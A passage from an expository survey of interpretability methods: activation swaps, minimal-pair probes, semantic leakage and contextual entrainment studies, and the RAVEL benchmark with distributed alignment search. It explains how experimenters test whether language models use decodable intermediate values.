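| the power B^D | 15 | 09 | 00 |
| the rounded quotient | 06 | 09 | 00 |
| the finished digit | 06 | 05 | 00 |

The two entries of 09 come from mixing the runs. The quotient is 25 with B = 10, but the output positions still have B = 16 from the base prompt, and 25 divided by 16 leaves a remainder of 9.

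So if the network used the quotient, the swap would have carried it over and changed the answer in all three conditions. Sources that differed in N left 100 per cent of the answers unchanged, as did sources that differed in B. Sources that differed in D produced the source's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. These results match only the first row of the table.

Changing only N is the strictest test of the quotient. The base and source inputs then share B and D, so transferring the quotient would have produced the source's answer in every pair, but the swap never produced it. Changing B is a weaker test because it doesn't affect the quotient when D is 0, where B^D is always 1. At the other positions, changing B can reveal whether a network takes B^D from the D token, which changing N cannot do.

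All four hypotheses make the same prediction for the source with a different D. If the experimenters had used only such sources, the success rate of 99.84 per cent would have looked like good evidence that the swap had transferred the quotient. The condition is still needed because it shows that the swap can affect the answer. Without it, the two null results could mean that the output positions hardly read the D token.

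The experimenters counted final answers, so they could have missed a weak influence from the quotients, as in the earlier example of the yes-or-no decision. Any such influence was too weak to change a single answer in the test.

### Cutting the connections

For a second kind of evidence, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from the output positions to the D token, layer by layer, and found that the early layers mattered most. In a smaller five-layer network, blocking the first two layers cut accuracy from 99.89 to 64.46 per cent. A swap at the second layer alone, with sources that differed in D, gave the source's answer 63.43 per cent of the time, the base's answer 21.42 per cent of the time, and neither about 15 per cent of the time.

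The timing counts somewhat against the quotients. Probes could read B^D at the D token in early layers, but the quotients became clearer in later layers, after much of the important reading had taken place. However, blocking attention can't distinguish a network that reads D from one that reads B^D, and neither can a swap in which only D differs. Swaps from sources with a different B rule out B^D.

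The experimenters then searched for a small set of connections that would be enough to do the task. Working backwards from the output positions, they kept a connection if blocking it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, then looked for the connections feeding into it. The search kept about 28 per cent of the possible connections between positions. With the rest blocked, the ten-layer networks still answered 93.40 per cent of the test prompts correctly. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

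The output positions in this reduced network receive N from its digits, B from its last digit and D from the D token. No connection runs from N or B to the D token, so the D token can't form a quotient, yet most of the answers are still right. This adds to the evidence from the swap, which left the quotients in place and changed only what the output positions read. The reduced network loses more than six percentage points of accuracy, however, and the search doesn't identify which of the blocked connections are responsible.

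The search's results depend on its thresholds, so the experimenters repeated it with nine settings for each network. Only one connection between the fields for N, B and D appeared, in 3 of the 27 searches. It ran from the letter "N" to the letter "B". That "N" is the first token of the prompt, so its state can't depend on the digits that come later, and the connection could not have carried the number's value.

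### Why unused quotients might be there

Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotients could be a by-product of shared weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to combine N, B and D at the output positions, it may also compute similar combinations at the D token that no later computation uses.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing and demonstrate it in small transformers. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half contained only the tokens that had been most frequent in the first. Tracking the most frequent token does not help predict the random half, but probes could still read it there. Rofin and colleagues then trained versions with separate weights for the two halves, and versions in which the training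 signal could not pass back through attention to earlier positions. Probes did worst on models with both restrictions, and removing either one improved their scores.

The second restriction matters because a state may also hold something that later positions read. The swap is evidence against this explanation for the quotients at the D token, which makes shared weights a more plausible one. But nobody has retrained the base-digit networks with separate weights to check.

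The training data may also explain why the networks didn't learn to rely on these quotients. Each training example appeared with its three fields in all six orders, and D comes last in only two of them. In the other four, the D token comes before N or B, so it can't hold a quotient that depends on both N and B. Taking only D from the D token works in every order.

### Unused on one route, and unused altogether

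The swap tests only one route, from the D token to the output positions. When the order is N, B, D, the D token can affect the answer only through this route, because no other positions follow it. For the final answer, the result therefore covers everything stored at the D token, but only in that order.

The network as a whole may still compute a quotient, because the output positions receive N, B and D and could carry out the textbook steps themselves. Darade and Thorat did not analyze that part of the computation, and they do not claim that the network avoids the formula. Their networks are also small, and all learned a single task. The five-layer network gave nearly the same results as the larger ones in the three-way swap, but it is too similar to them to show what a large language model would do.

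Whether a quantity seems unused can also depend on where the experimenter intervenes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points when they removed the eight residual-stream directions that best carried this distance, but by 48.5 when they removed eight random directions. When they removed probe directions from the queries and keys, eight at a time, the share of attention going to the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78, from nearly 1. They concluded that attention probably uses this information. However, they give no comparison with random directions for the second test, and random removals had been very damaging in the first.

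The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. They took an object that appeared in both a one-object and a two-object image and copied its state from the two-object image into the other. In the middle layers this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although probes decoded the count poorly there. In the last layers the swap had no effect, even though probes decoded the count with over 90 per cent accuracy. The network produces its answer from a separate summary token, and by the last layers the object's state has little chance left to affect that answer.

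### An intermediate quantity that carries over

Swaps can also show that a network does use a decodable intermediate quantity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model lists of 29 numbers in which the steps between consecutive numbers eventually repeat. One list ends at 450, and the next step is −8, so the correct continuation is 442. The same step occurs earlier in the list, from 417 to 409, and probes could read that earlier step from the model's state at 409.

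The base run was a list of 100s. The experimenters copied the state at 409 into this run from a chosen layer onwards, along with the final position's queries, so that the model would attend to the right position. If the state supplies the step, the model should predict 100 − 8 = 92, which continues neither list. Across 100 lists, the probability of the number expected under this hypothesis rose sharply when the swap was at that token and began at about layer 14 or later.

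A rise in probability is weaker evidence than a count of answers, because a number can become more probable without becoming the model's first choice. The experimenters also used only lists that the model had continued correctly, and they imported the queries, so the model did not have to find the right token itself. But neither the source's answer nor its last number would produce 92, so Chowdhury and colleagues have direct evidence that the model can take a step from one list and add it to a number from another.

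## Irrelevant numbers and colour words: traces that reach the answer position

The base-digit networks learned a single task, and every number in their prompts could affect the answer, but ordinary word problems can also contain irrelevant text. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether such text leaves a trace at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. It does, even when the text is a colour word in a sentence labelled as unrelated. Ordinary probes mostly miss these traces, so Merin used a more sensitive kind. For values that a model might compute from its inputs, Merin also developed a subspace swap that removes the effect of copied inputs.

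### Prompts that differ in one token

Most of these measurements come from Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer, which passes its states through the same stack of layers several times (here up to four). The prompt contained four solved arithmetic problems, a new problem and the word "Answer:". Merin took one number in the new problem and made ten versions of the prompt, one for each possible last digit. These versions form a minimal-pair family, which means they differ in only one token, so any difference between their later states must come from that token.

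To read the digit, Merin averaged a family's ten states at the last prompt token, subtracted the average from each state, and trained a probe on what remained. Merin then tested the probe on digits in families built from questions it had not seen. Merin repeated the test with an added sentence, "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 benches", varying either its number or a colour word placed before "benches". The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges over different stages of the computation. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

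| Token that varies | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| digit of a number the problem needs | 92–97 | 15–23 |
| digit of a number in the unrelated sentence | 96–100 | 14–30 |
| colour word in the unrelated sentence | 99–100 | 19–40 |

A probe trained only on digits needed to solve the problem could also decode the irrelevant ones, with 78 to 97 per cent accuracy. This suggests that Ouro-1.4B represents a digit in much the same way at the last token whether or not the problem needs it. A difference in the later states alone would be little evidence of this, because changing any token is likely to alter them somehow.

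Changing the irrelevant digit altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6 per cent of families, so the trace is a copy of the digit rather than an early sign of a different answer. There could still be a weaker influence on the probabilities, and Merin did not run a swap on this trace.

### Why an ordinary probe misses the digit

An ordinary probe takes one prompt's state at a time, and states differ far more between questions than between digits. Suppose one number in the state is the sum of a large part that depends on the question and a small part that depends on the digit. The large part is 40 for a question about stickers and 43 for one about trains, and the digit 7 adds 0.3 to either. The probe receives only the sums, 40.3 and 43.3, so it cannot separate the digit's part from the question's. If the ten digits' contributions average zero, the family averages are 40 and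 43, and subtracting each average from its sum leaves 0.3 in both cases.

In the real models, even along the directions that best separate the digits, the digit accounts for at most a few per cent of the variation. The ordinary probe improves only slowly with more training data. With 5,249 different questions, the best ordinary probe reached 36 per cent in Ouro-1.4B. With 45,249 questions, the best result in either of two larger models was 52 per cent, at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, while minimal pairs gave 86 per cent on the same test questions. The minimal-pair probe has an advantage because it uses other versions of the question it is tested on. Without those versions it can't work, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read the digit from a single new prompt.

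A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied when language models work out intermediate results, and counted a value as present if a probe could read it at least 90 per cent of the time. Merin applied their probe to a number written in the problem. At the last prompt token, the probe read that number only 59 per cent of the time, so it would count as absent, even though it could be read every time using minimal pairs.

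A successful probe is also ambiguous, because the probe may have computed the value itself. If a state holds copies of the inputs 3 and 4, a linear probe that gives each a weight of 1 outputs 7, even if the model never added them. Every token Merin varied left a trace at the last position, so a probe there could do this kind of computation. Like Darade and Thorat, Merin therefore compared each probe with one trained on the inputs alone. Even if the probe trained on the model's states scores higher, the model may have combined the inputs in a way unrelated to the value being probed.

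### Removing the copy before the swap

Copies also complicate subspace swaps. Merin studied this in Qwen2.5-7B with problems from Kudo and colleagues. The prompt defines b as the sum or difference of two digits, defines a as a third digit plus or minus b, and asks for a. In the version Merin used, the model writes b and then a, for example "b = 5, a = 6". Merin tested whether the model has worked out b before it writes anything, at the last token of b's equation in the prompt. That token is the second of the two digits being added or subtracted.

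The copy-controlled swap works as follows.

1. Using other problems, average the states for each value of b, and find the directions along which these averages differ.
2. Do the same for the copied input, here the second digit.
3. Remove from b's directions the part that lies along the copied digit's directions.
4. Swap only what is left from the source run into the base run. In the formula for a subspace swap, P projects onto these remaining directions.
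5. Let the model continue, and count how often it writes the source's value of b.
6. Repeat with the same number of random directions, and with the whole state.

Merin counts the value as used if the swap succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the random swap and the confidence interval lies above zero. It counts the value as unused if the whole interval is below 2 points. Anything in between is unclear. If even the whole-state swap has too little effect, Merin gives no verdict, because the test could not have detected a used value.

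The third step is necessary because b is correlated with the digits that make it up. Suppose both digits can only be 1 or 2, b is their sum, and the state holds only a copy of the second digit. The average state is 1 when b is 2, 1.5 when b is 3, and 2 when b is 4. These averages differ, so the first step finds a direction for b even though the state doesn't contain b. If the base is 1 + 1 and the source is 1 + 2, swapping along this direction changes the copied digit from 1 to 2. The model later adds 1 and 2 and writes 3, as it would if the swap had transferred b.

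The results in Qwen2.5-7B show how much difference this makes.

| What the swap replaced at the end of b's equation | Pairs in which the model wrote the source's b |
|---|---|
| the whole state | 96% |
| the copied digit's directions | 96% |
| b's directions, with the copy left in | 30% |
| b's directions, with the copy removed | 2% |

Nearly all of the 30 per cent effect came from the copied digit, which the model needs to compute b later. The remaining 2 per cent is slightly more than random directions produced, and it counts as unclear under the rule. A researcher who saw only the 30 per cent would probably conclude that the model had worked out b before it started writing.

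Removing the copy can also hide real use, because a value and its inputs may share directions. Merin trained five small transformers on a task with an intermediate value that they never write, and confirmed by other means where they use it. Removing the copies of both inputs left 26 to 44 per cent of the value's directions, and the swap then detected the value in only three of the five models. In another, the result was "not used", although the same swap without the removal changed 97 per cent of the answers. Removing one input's copy left 55 to 67 per cent, and the swap detected the value in all five. In the Qwen2.5-7B test above, 75 to 85 per cent of b's directions remained, so removing too much probably doesn't fully explain the drop from 30 to 2 per cent.

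### A country that the model never writes

To check that the swap can detect an unwritten value in a pretrained model, Merin used two-hop recall, a task in which the answer depends on an intermediate fact. The prompt gave three worked examples, followed by "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to get from the city to the country and then to the capital, but it writes only the capital. Merin used 1,038 cities for which Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly, spread across 25 countries.

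Suppose the base is about Lyon and the source is about Munich. If the swapped state supplies the country, the answer should change from Paris to Berlin. A source about Marseille is a control. It changes the city but not the country, so the answer should remain Paris. In preliminary whole-state swaps at the last token of the city's name, sources about cities in another country changed the answer to that country's capital 82 to 84 per cent of the time in layers 4 to 12, while sources about cities in the same country left it unchanged 99 per cent of the time.

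For the subspace swap, Merin found 24 directions that separate the countries and removed the part that could come from the spelling of the city's name. Merin made the swap after layers 8, 12 and 16. The table shows how often the answer became the capital of the source's country.

| What the swap replaced | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | 85% | 0% |
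| the country's directions, copy removed | 79% | 0% |
| the directions of the city's name | 0% | 0% |
| random directions | 0% | 0% |

A simple classifier could identify the country from the model's state at both the city's token and the prompt's last token. It was most accurate at the last token, just before the answer, where it was right 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 onwards. But swapping the state there had almost no effect up to layer 20, so the model was not using the country at that position in those layers. At layer 20, swapping the whole state at the city's token still changed 58 per cent of the answers. By layer 24 the model had found the capital, so that swap changed no answers, while a swap at the last token always changed the answer.

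The subspace swap's zero effect at the last token adds little, since replacing the whole state there has no effect either. It shows only that the subspace swap doesn't create an effect of its own at that position, which is a known risk of swapping parts of states. The swap that gave 79 per cent would give the same result if the state at the city's token already held "Berlin" rather than "Germany", because each country has one capital and directions that separate countries also separate capitals. Swapping the same directions into a question about the country's language or currency could distinguish the two possibilities.

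### Where the tests failed or gave no verdict

Merin also wanted to know whether a model forms a particular intermediate value or only mixes its inputs. The test compares problems that differ in one operation. In a problem about stickers, "gave her 13 more" requires addition, while "took 13 of hers" requires subtraction. A state that holds the intermediate value should represent the sum in the first case and the difference in the second.

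The first version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed its own check. It did not detect the value one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, where the model must have had it. Probes could read almost any function of the two digits there, including random ones, with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish the right function from the others. Merin replaced accuracy with the share of the state's variation that each function explains. The new version passed two fresh checks in pretrained models and gave no false alarms on 420 sets of synthetic states. However, it also detected the value at positions where the five small transformers did not use it, and it gave one false alarm on a further 270 synthetic sets. The test can suggest that a value is present, but it cannot show whether the model uses it.

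In Ouro-1.4B, the test gave a positive result for problems such as 30 + 30 − 13, where the model never writes the intermediate sum of 60. The signal accounted for less than 1 per cent of the remaining variation. It could also come from a state that mixes the answer, 47, with a copy of the last number, 13. These add up to 60, so no probe could distinguish such a state from one that holds the sum. Swapping activations along the sum's directions gave the source problem's answer in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for random directions and 91 per cent for the answer's directions. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum at that position.

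The result for Qwen2.5-7B is clearer when it has to answer directly, without writing b first. Merin swapped the activations at all five positions between the end of b's equation and the token just before the answer, at every layer. In one set of pairs, base and source had the same answer. For example, the base could be 2 + b with b = 3 + 1, and the source 1 + b with b = 3 + 2. Both give 6, but transferring b alone would give 2 + 5 = 7. The swap produced the answer expected from transferring b alone in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs, whereas swapping the token of the digit that differed gave the predicted answer in 88 to 90 per cent. The model therefore doesn't pass b along by itself through these positions.

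Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the positions carry a finished answer, because the swap would replace 6 with 6. When Merin used pairs with different answers, the same swap gave the source's answer in about 8 per cent of cases, mostly because of the state at the "=" just before the answer position. That rate doesn't meet the rule for a positive result, though it is too high to dismiss. For the versions in which the model writes out its steps, Merin drew no conclusion about whether it holds b beforehand.

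Merin fixed most of the decision rules before running the experiments and reports which analyses came later. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its conclusions about computed values rest mainly on two pretrained models and a few simple kinds of problem.

### Irrelevant words that change the output

The irrelevant digits in Merin's problems almost never changed the start of the answer, but irrelevant words do affect what a model writes. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for this effect. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Told that a man likes koalas, it named eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

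They wrote 109 test prompts, each containing a concept that should not matter, and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. For the koalas, the control was simply "His favorite food is". A test output scores 1 if it is closer in meaning to the concept than the control output is, 0 if the control output is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and it should be about 50 for a model without leakage.

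All 13 models tested, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, had Leak-Rates well above 50. The rates ranged from 67 to 78 with one automatic measure of similarity, 61 to 72 with another, and 73 to 86 with a third. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also compared the outputs, and the largest Llama 3 model had a Leak-Rate of 67 based on their judgements. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base models.

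The Leak-Rate records how often an output moves towards the concept, but not how far. Repetition can also inflate it. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested smaller Qwen2.5 models and found that one often just repeated a colour from the prompt. This counts as leakage even when repeating the colour is a sensible way to refer back to something.

Many of Smilga's prompts differ only in a colour, which allows a more direct comparison. In one example, the prompts began "The house was painted", named one of four colours, and ended "She saw a". The smallest model wrote about a tree in the yard for all four colours. The largest wrote "ghostly figure" after charcoal black and "squirrel on the roof" after chestnut brown. Since the rest of the prompt stayed the same, the colour must have influenced the largest model's choice. The smallest model seems to leak less partly because it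 is generally insensitive to the start of the prompt, so it isn't necessarily better at judging relevance.

It is also unclear whether this influence is a mistake. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger association than natural text would contain, but their metric compares outputs only with those for the control prompt. Texts tend to stay on one topic, so a mention of koalas may make eucalyptus more likely in human writing too. A Leak-Rate above 50 shows that the concept affects the output, but not that the effect is stronger than in natural text.

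### A concept that belongs to someone else

The model might also be inferring something about the person, since somebody who likes yellow could conceivably enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association*. They linked a concept to one person and asked about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and compared these prompts with ones where both sentences were about the same person. They used 246 concepts and nine models.

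Every model still had a Leak-Rate above 50 per cent when the people differed, and four of the nine had a higher rate than when they matched. Building up a profile of Michael would not explain why koalas in a sentence about Henry affect the food predicted for Michael. However, the control prompt was only "Michael's favorite food is", without any sentence about Henry. Adding a sentence such as "Henry likes music" to the control would have isolated the effect of the koalas better.

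In a second experiment, on gender stereotypes, Chen and colleagues compared "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with a control sentence, "Someone was walking down the street". They measured the probabilities of words such as "She" and "He" at the start of the next sentence. Across four base models, a stereotyped place or object that was merely nearby shifted the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average. If the logarithms are natural, this multiplies the odds by about 1.9. When the person actively engaged with the place or object, for example by shopping at the store, the shift was 0.81. These controls are not perfect either, since gender-neutral concepts also moved the odds slightly towards female words.

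### What only a swap could add

If changing one word in a prompt changes the model's output probabilities, the model uses information from that word. But as with the bus stops in the two-value example, changing the text doesn't show how that information reaches the answer. The association with koalas could reach it through the state at "Michael", through the state at "is", or by attention directly to the word "koalas".

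A swap could distinguish these routes. The base could be "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and the source the same text with "horses" in place of "koalas". The experimenter would copy the state at "Michael" after a middle layer from the source into the base and compare the probabilities of "eucalyptus" and "hay". If the association passes through that state, "hay" should become more likely and "eucalyptus" less likely, even though the base prompt still mentions koalas. If nothing changes, swapping the state at "koalas" after successively later layers would show when it stops affecting later positions. As a control, the source could be the base text with "Peter" in place of "Henry", which should have little effect.

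No one appears to have published such a swap, or even a deletion experiment, on this kind of semantic leakage in text models. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied a related question by telling models to avoid a concept. Probes could still detect the concept in the models' internal states, and the outputs drifted towards it although the models never named it. They did not alter those states, so their results can't show that the detected concept caused the drift.

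When a prompt asks an image generator to include certain words in the picture, for instance on a sign, their meaning can also affect the rest of the scene. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) reports that masking parts of the prompt's internal representation in one model reduced this effect and left the written words largely intact.

The closest work on text models concerns repeated words rather than associations. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a word becomes more likely in the output because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random. They call this contextual entrainment. Setting the outputs of 3 to 10 per cent of the attention heads to zero greatly reduced it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off a shared set of 2 to 4 per cent of the heads lowered the average effect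 from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off equally many random heads left it almost unchanged at 2.01.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, applied the method to prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence weakens the model's preference for Beijing over Tokyo, and they measured how much of the lost preference returned when they switched off 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A recovery of 1 means the preference returned to its level without the first sentence. Across 19 kinds of relation, the best general set of heads gave an average recovery of 1.46. If the first sentence had lowered the preference from 6 to 2, for example, a recovery of 1.46 would raise it to about 7.8, above the original 6.

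Deleting these heads therefore does more than cancel the distraction, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Swapping in their outputs from another prompt would allow a more specific prediction. If that prompt began "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi", the model should shift some probability from Tokyo to Nairobi.

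## Facts about cities: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The state at a city's name holds many facts about the city. When a swap changes the answer to one question, as in Merin's test with capitals, the new answer doesn't show which of these facts moved. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that also tests whether the other facts stay the same. To claim that certain directions hold a city's country, a researcher has to show that swapping them changes the model's answers about the country and leaves its answers about everything else unchanged.

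### A swap from Tokyo into Paris

Suppose the base prompt asks about Paris and the source is "Tokyo is a large city", which mentions Tokyo without asking about it. The experimenter swaps part of the state at the last token of the city's name. The table gives the expected answers to six questions about Paris, depending on what the swapped directions hold.

| Question about Paris | No swap | Country only | Country and language | Everything about the city |
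|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | France | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| continent | Europe | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| language | French | French | Japanese | Japanese |
| latitude | 49 | 49 | 49 | 36 |
| longitude | 2 | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris | Asia/Tokyo |

RAVEL requires the answers in the "country only" column. They place the city in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible, but a model can give these answers if it looks up the country and the continent separately.

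The benchmark turns the requirement into two scores. For directions that are supposed to hold an attribute A,

Cause(A) = share of swaps, on questions about A, after which the model gives the source's value of A

Iso(A) = share of swaps, on questions about another attribute, after which the model still gives the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

The combined score is their mean:

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

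In the "country only" column, both scores are 1. Directions that hold the language as well as the country have a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 4/5, which gives a combined score of 0.9. Swapping everything gives a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, so the combined score is 0.5. Directions with no effect also get 0.5, because swapping them leaves all the other answers unchanged. We therefore have to compare a combined score with 0.5 rather than zero.

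Some pairs of cities make the test easier to pass. If the source city were Berlin, the continent would stay "Europe" even if the swap transferred it.

### Entities, prompts and held-out splits

RAVEL covers 6,828 entities of five types.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
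| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
| physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| occupation | duty, industry, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

The base prompt always asks about an attribute. The source prompt either asks about one too or is a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the entity. Huang and colleagues tested the benchmark on Llama2-7B, Meta's 2023 model. They kept 2,800 entities and the prompts on which the model did best, which gave it an accuracy of 94 to 97 per cent without a swap, depending on the entity type.

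They also split the data in two ways. In the Entity split, half of the entities are for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final test, and the prompt templates are the same throughout. In the Context split, the entities stay the same and the templates differ.

The linear probe results show why the choice of split between training and test data matters. A probe on layer 7 predicted a verb's definition almost perfectly in new prompts when the verb was in its training data, but only 3 per cent of the time for new verbs. For a verb in the training data, the probe only has to identify the verb and match it to its label. When probes predicted a city's country, accuracy was about 100 per cent for cities in the training data and 78 per cent for new ones.

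### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues applied to BERT and to the network that compares pairs of objects, uses the effects of swaps to learn which directions to swap. Llama2-7B's state at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. DAS rotates this list into new coordinates, swaps the first k of them, and rotates back. This is the subspace swap from the first section with P = RᵀDR, where R is now a learned rotation and D selects the first k coordinates.

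Only the first k rows of R affect the result, so Huang and colleagues learned just those rows, as a matrix W whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The projection is then P = WᵀW.

1. Start with k random perpendicular directions.
2. Take a base prompt that asks for the country of Paris and a source prompt about Tokyo.
3. Swap along the current directions and let the remaining layers run.
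4. Compute the loss, which is small if the model now gives "Japan" a high probability.
5. Adjust the directions slightly so that the loss falls, and repeat with other pairs.

The loss for one pair is

L_cause = −log p(source's value of A, after the swap)

The loss is 1.61 if the swap gives "Japan" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives "Japan" a probability of 0.9. The gradient of the loss passes back through the later layers to W, but the model's weights never change. The method therefore can't teach the model a new fact, although it can search very widely for directions that have the desired effect.

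With k = 128, for example, W has 128 × 4,096 numbers, over half a million, that can be adjusted to fit the training pairs. A high score on those pairs is therefore weak evidence, as with the earlier DAS result on BERT. RAVEL instead learns the directions from some cities and tests them on others.

The experimenter has to choose k and the layer separately. Huang and colleagues tried k = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, and kept the value with the best combined score on the data reserved for choosing settings. They used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. Repeating the search at every layer and token takes a lot of computation, and *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the search with an additional network.

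The DAS loss does not account for the other attributes. Suppose one coordinate of the state holds the country and another holds the language. Swapping only the first gives the same probability of "Japan" as swapping both, so the loss is the same and training does not favor the smaller swap.

Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds questions about the other attributes to the training:

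L = L_cause + average over the other attributes A* of L_iso(A*)

L_iso(A*) = −log p(base's value of A*, after the same swap)

Suppose swapping both coordinates reduces the probability of "French" to 0.05 when the question is about the language of Paris. The loss on that question is 3.0, and since a city has five other attributes, it adds 0.6 to the total. Swapping only the country's coordinate avoids this penalty, so training now favours it.

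### What the methods scored on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared DAS with several other ways of choosing what to swap. The table gives combined scores in per cent, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| principal components | directions of greatest variation, selected with a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
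| sparse autoencoder | learned features of which only a few are active at a time, selected with a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| adversarial probe | directions that a linear classifier needs in order to read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| neuron mask | individual neurons, selected by the effects of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| multi-task neuron mask | the same, with penalties for other changes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
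| DAS | learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| multi-task DAS | learned directions, with penalties for other changes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap with no effect would score nearly 50, and several of these methods scored lower. Swapping the whole state should also score about 50 if it transferred every fact about the source. Its score was lower than that, possibly because the model splits many names into several tokens. For "Paris", the experimenters replaced only the state at the last token, "is", and left the rest of the name unchanged.

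Multi-task training raised the DAS score by 3.6 points for new entities and 8.3 for new prompts. These results come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The effect on isolation is much larger than the effect on the combined score. The two versions of DAS compare as follows for the country of new cities.

| Directions for the country | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|
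| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 |

The multi-task directions scored 18 points lower than the DAS directions on cause but 53 points higher on isolation. A researcher who checked only whether the country changed would have preferred the DAS directions, even though they usually changed the other answers as well.

A good isolation score can also come from a swap that does very little. On new verbs, multi-task DAS changed the past tense in only 1.2 per cent of the relevant swaps and had an isolation score of 88.4. Ordinary DAS scored 92.0 for cause and 11.9 for isolation. The mean scores of the two methods are similar, at 45 and 52, even though one swap changed almost nothing and the other almost everything. Neither method scored well on both measures, plausibly because the past tense and the singular form both depend on the verb's stem, which makes them hard to change separately.

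### When another attribute changes too

Some pairs of attributes remained hard to separate, especially country from language and latitude from longitude. This was true for all five methods that used labels to find what to swap. There are at least three possible explanations for such a failure, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

The experimenter may have chosen poor directions. Swapping the continent directions found by ordinary DAS changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Multi-task DAS found directions in the same model that mostly avoided this, so the earlier failure came from the search. The repeated trouble with country and language is harder to blame on the choice of directions, because methods with different training objectives all ran into it. However, these methods were all limited to a single token and to linear directions or individual neurons, and they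 all learned from cities whose country is a good guide to their language.

The model may also store the two facts in overlapping directions, so no swap of this kind can change one without changing the other. That overlap would be a property of the model, but it wouldn't be leaked information in the sense used here, because the state at "Paris" should contain the language of Paris.

How much the attributes overlap can depend on the layer. Multi-task DAS could change the country fairly often from layer 8 onwards, but the isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Testing only layer 8 would have made the country look much more entangled with the other attributes than it was at layer 16.

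Finally, one attribute may depend on the other. If the later layers compute the continent from the country, then replacing France with Japan should change "Europe" to "Asia". The isolation score would count this change as an error even though the directions hold only the country. Huang and colleagues point out that a country determines its continent but not the reverse, yet their score requires every other attribute to stay the same.

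Multi-task DAS rarely changed the continent when it swapped the country, which is some evidence that Llama2-7B doesn't rely on such a dependence at that layer. The evidence is limited because the training penalised changes to the continent. Training could therefore have avoided directions that the model uses for both answers and found others that affect only the country. Learned directions can also change an answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, and neither score would detect this.

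A better source city could separate some of these explanations. When Tokyo is the source and Paris is the base, the language becomes "Japanese" whether the swap transfers the city's language or the model works it out from the new country. Montreal is more informative because it is a mainly French-speaking city in a mainly English-speaking country. Suppose the base is "People in Tokyo speak" and the experimenter swaps in Montreal's country directions. "Japanese" would mean that the language stayed separate, "French" would mean that the directions also held Montreal's language, and "English" would mean that the model derived the language from Canada. RAVEL's isolation score counts "French" and "English" as the same kind of failure.

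### Newer models and methods

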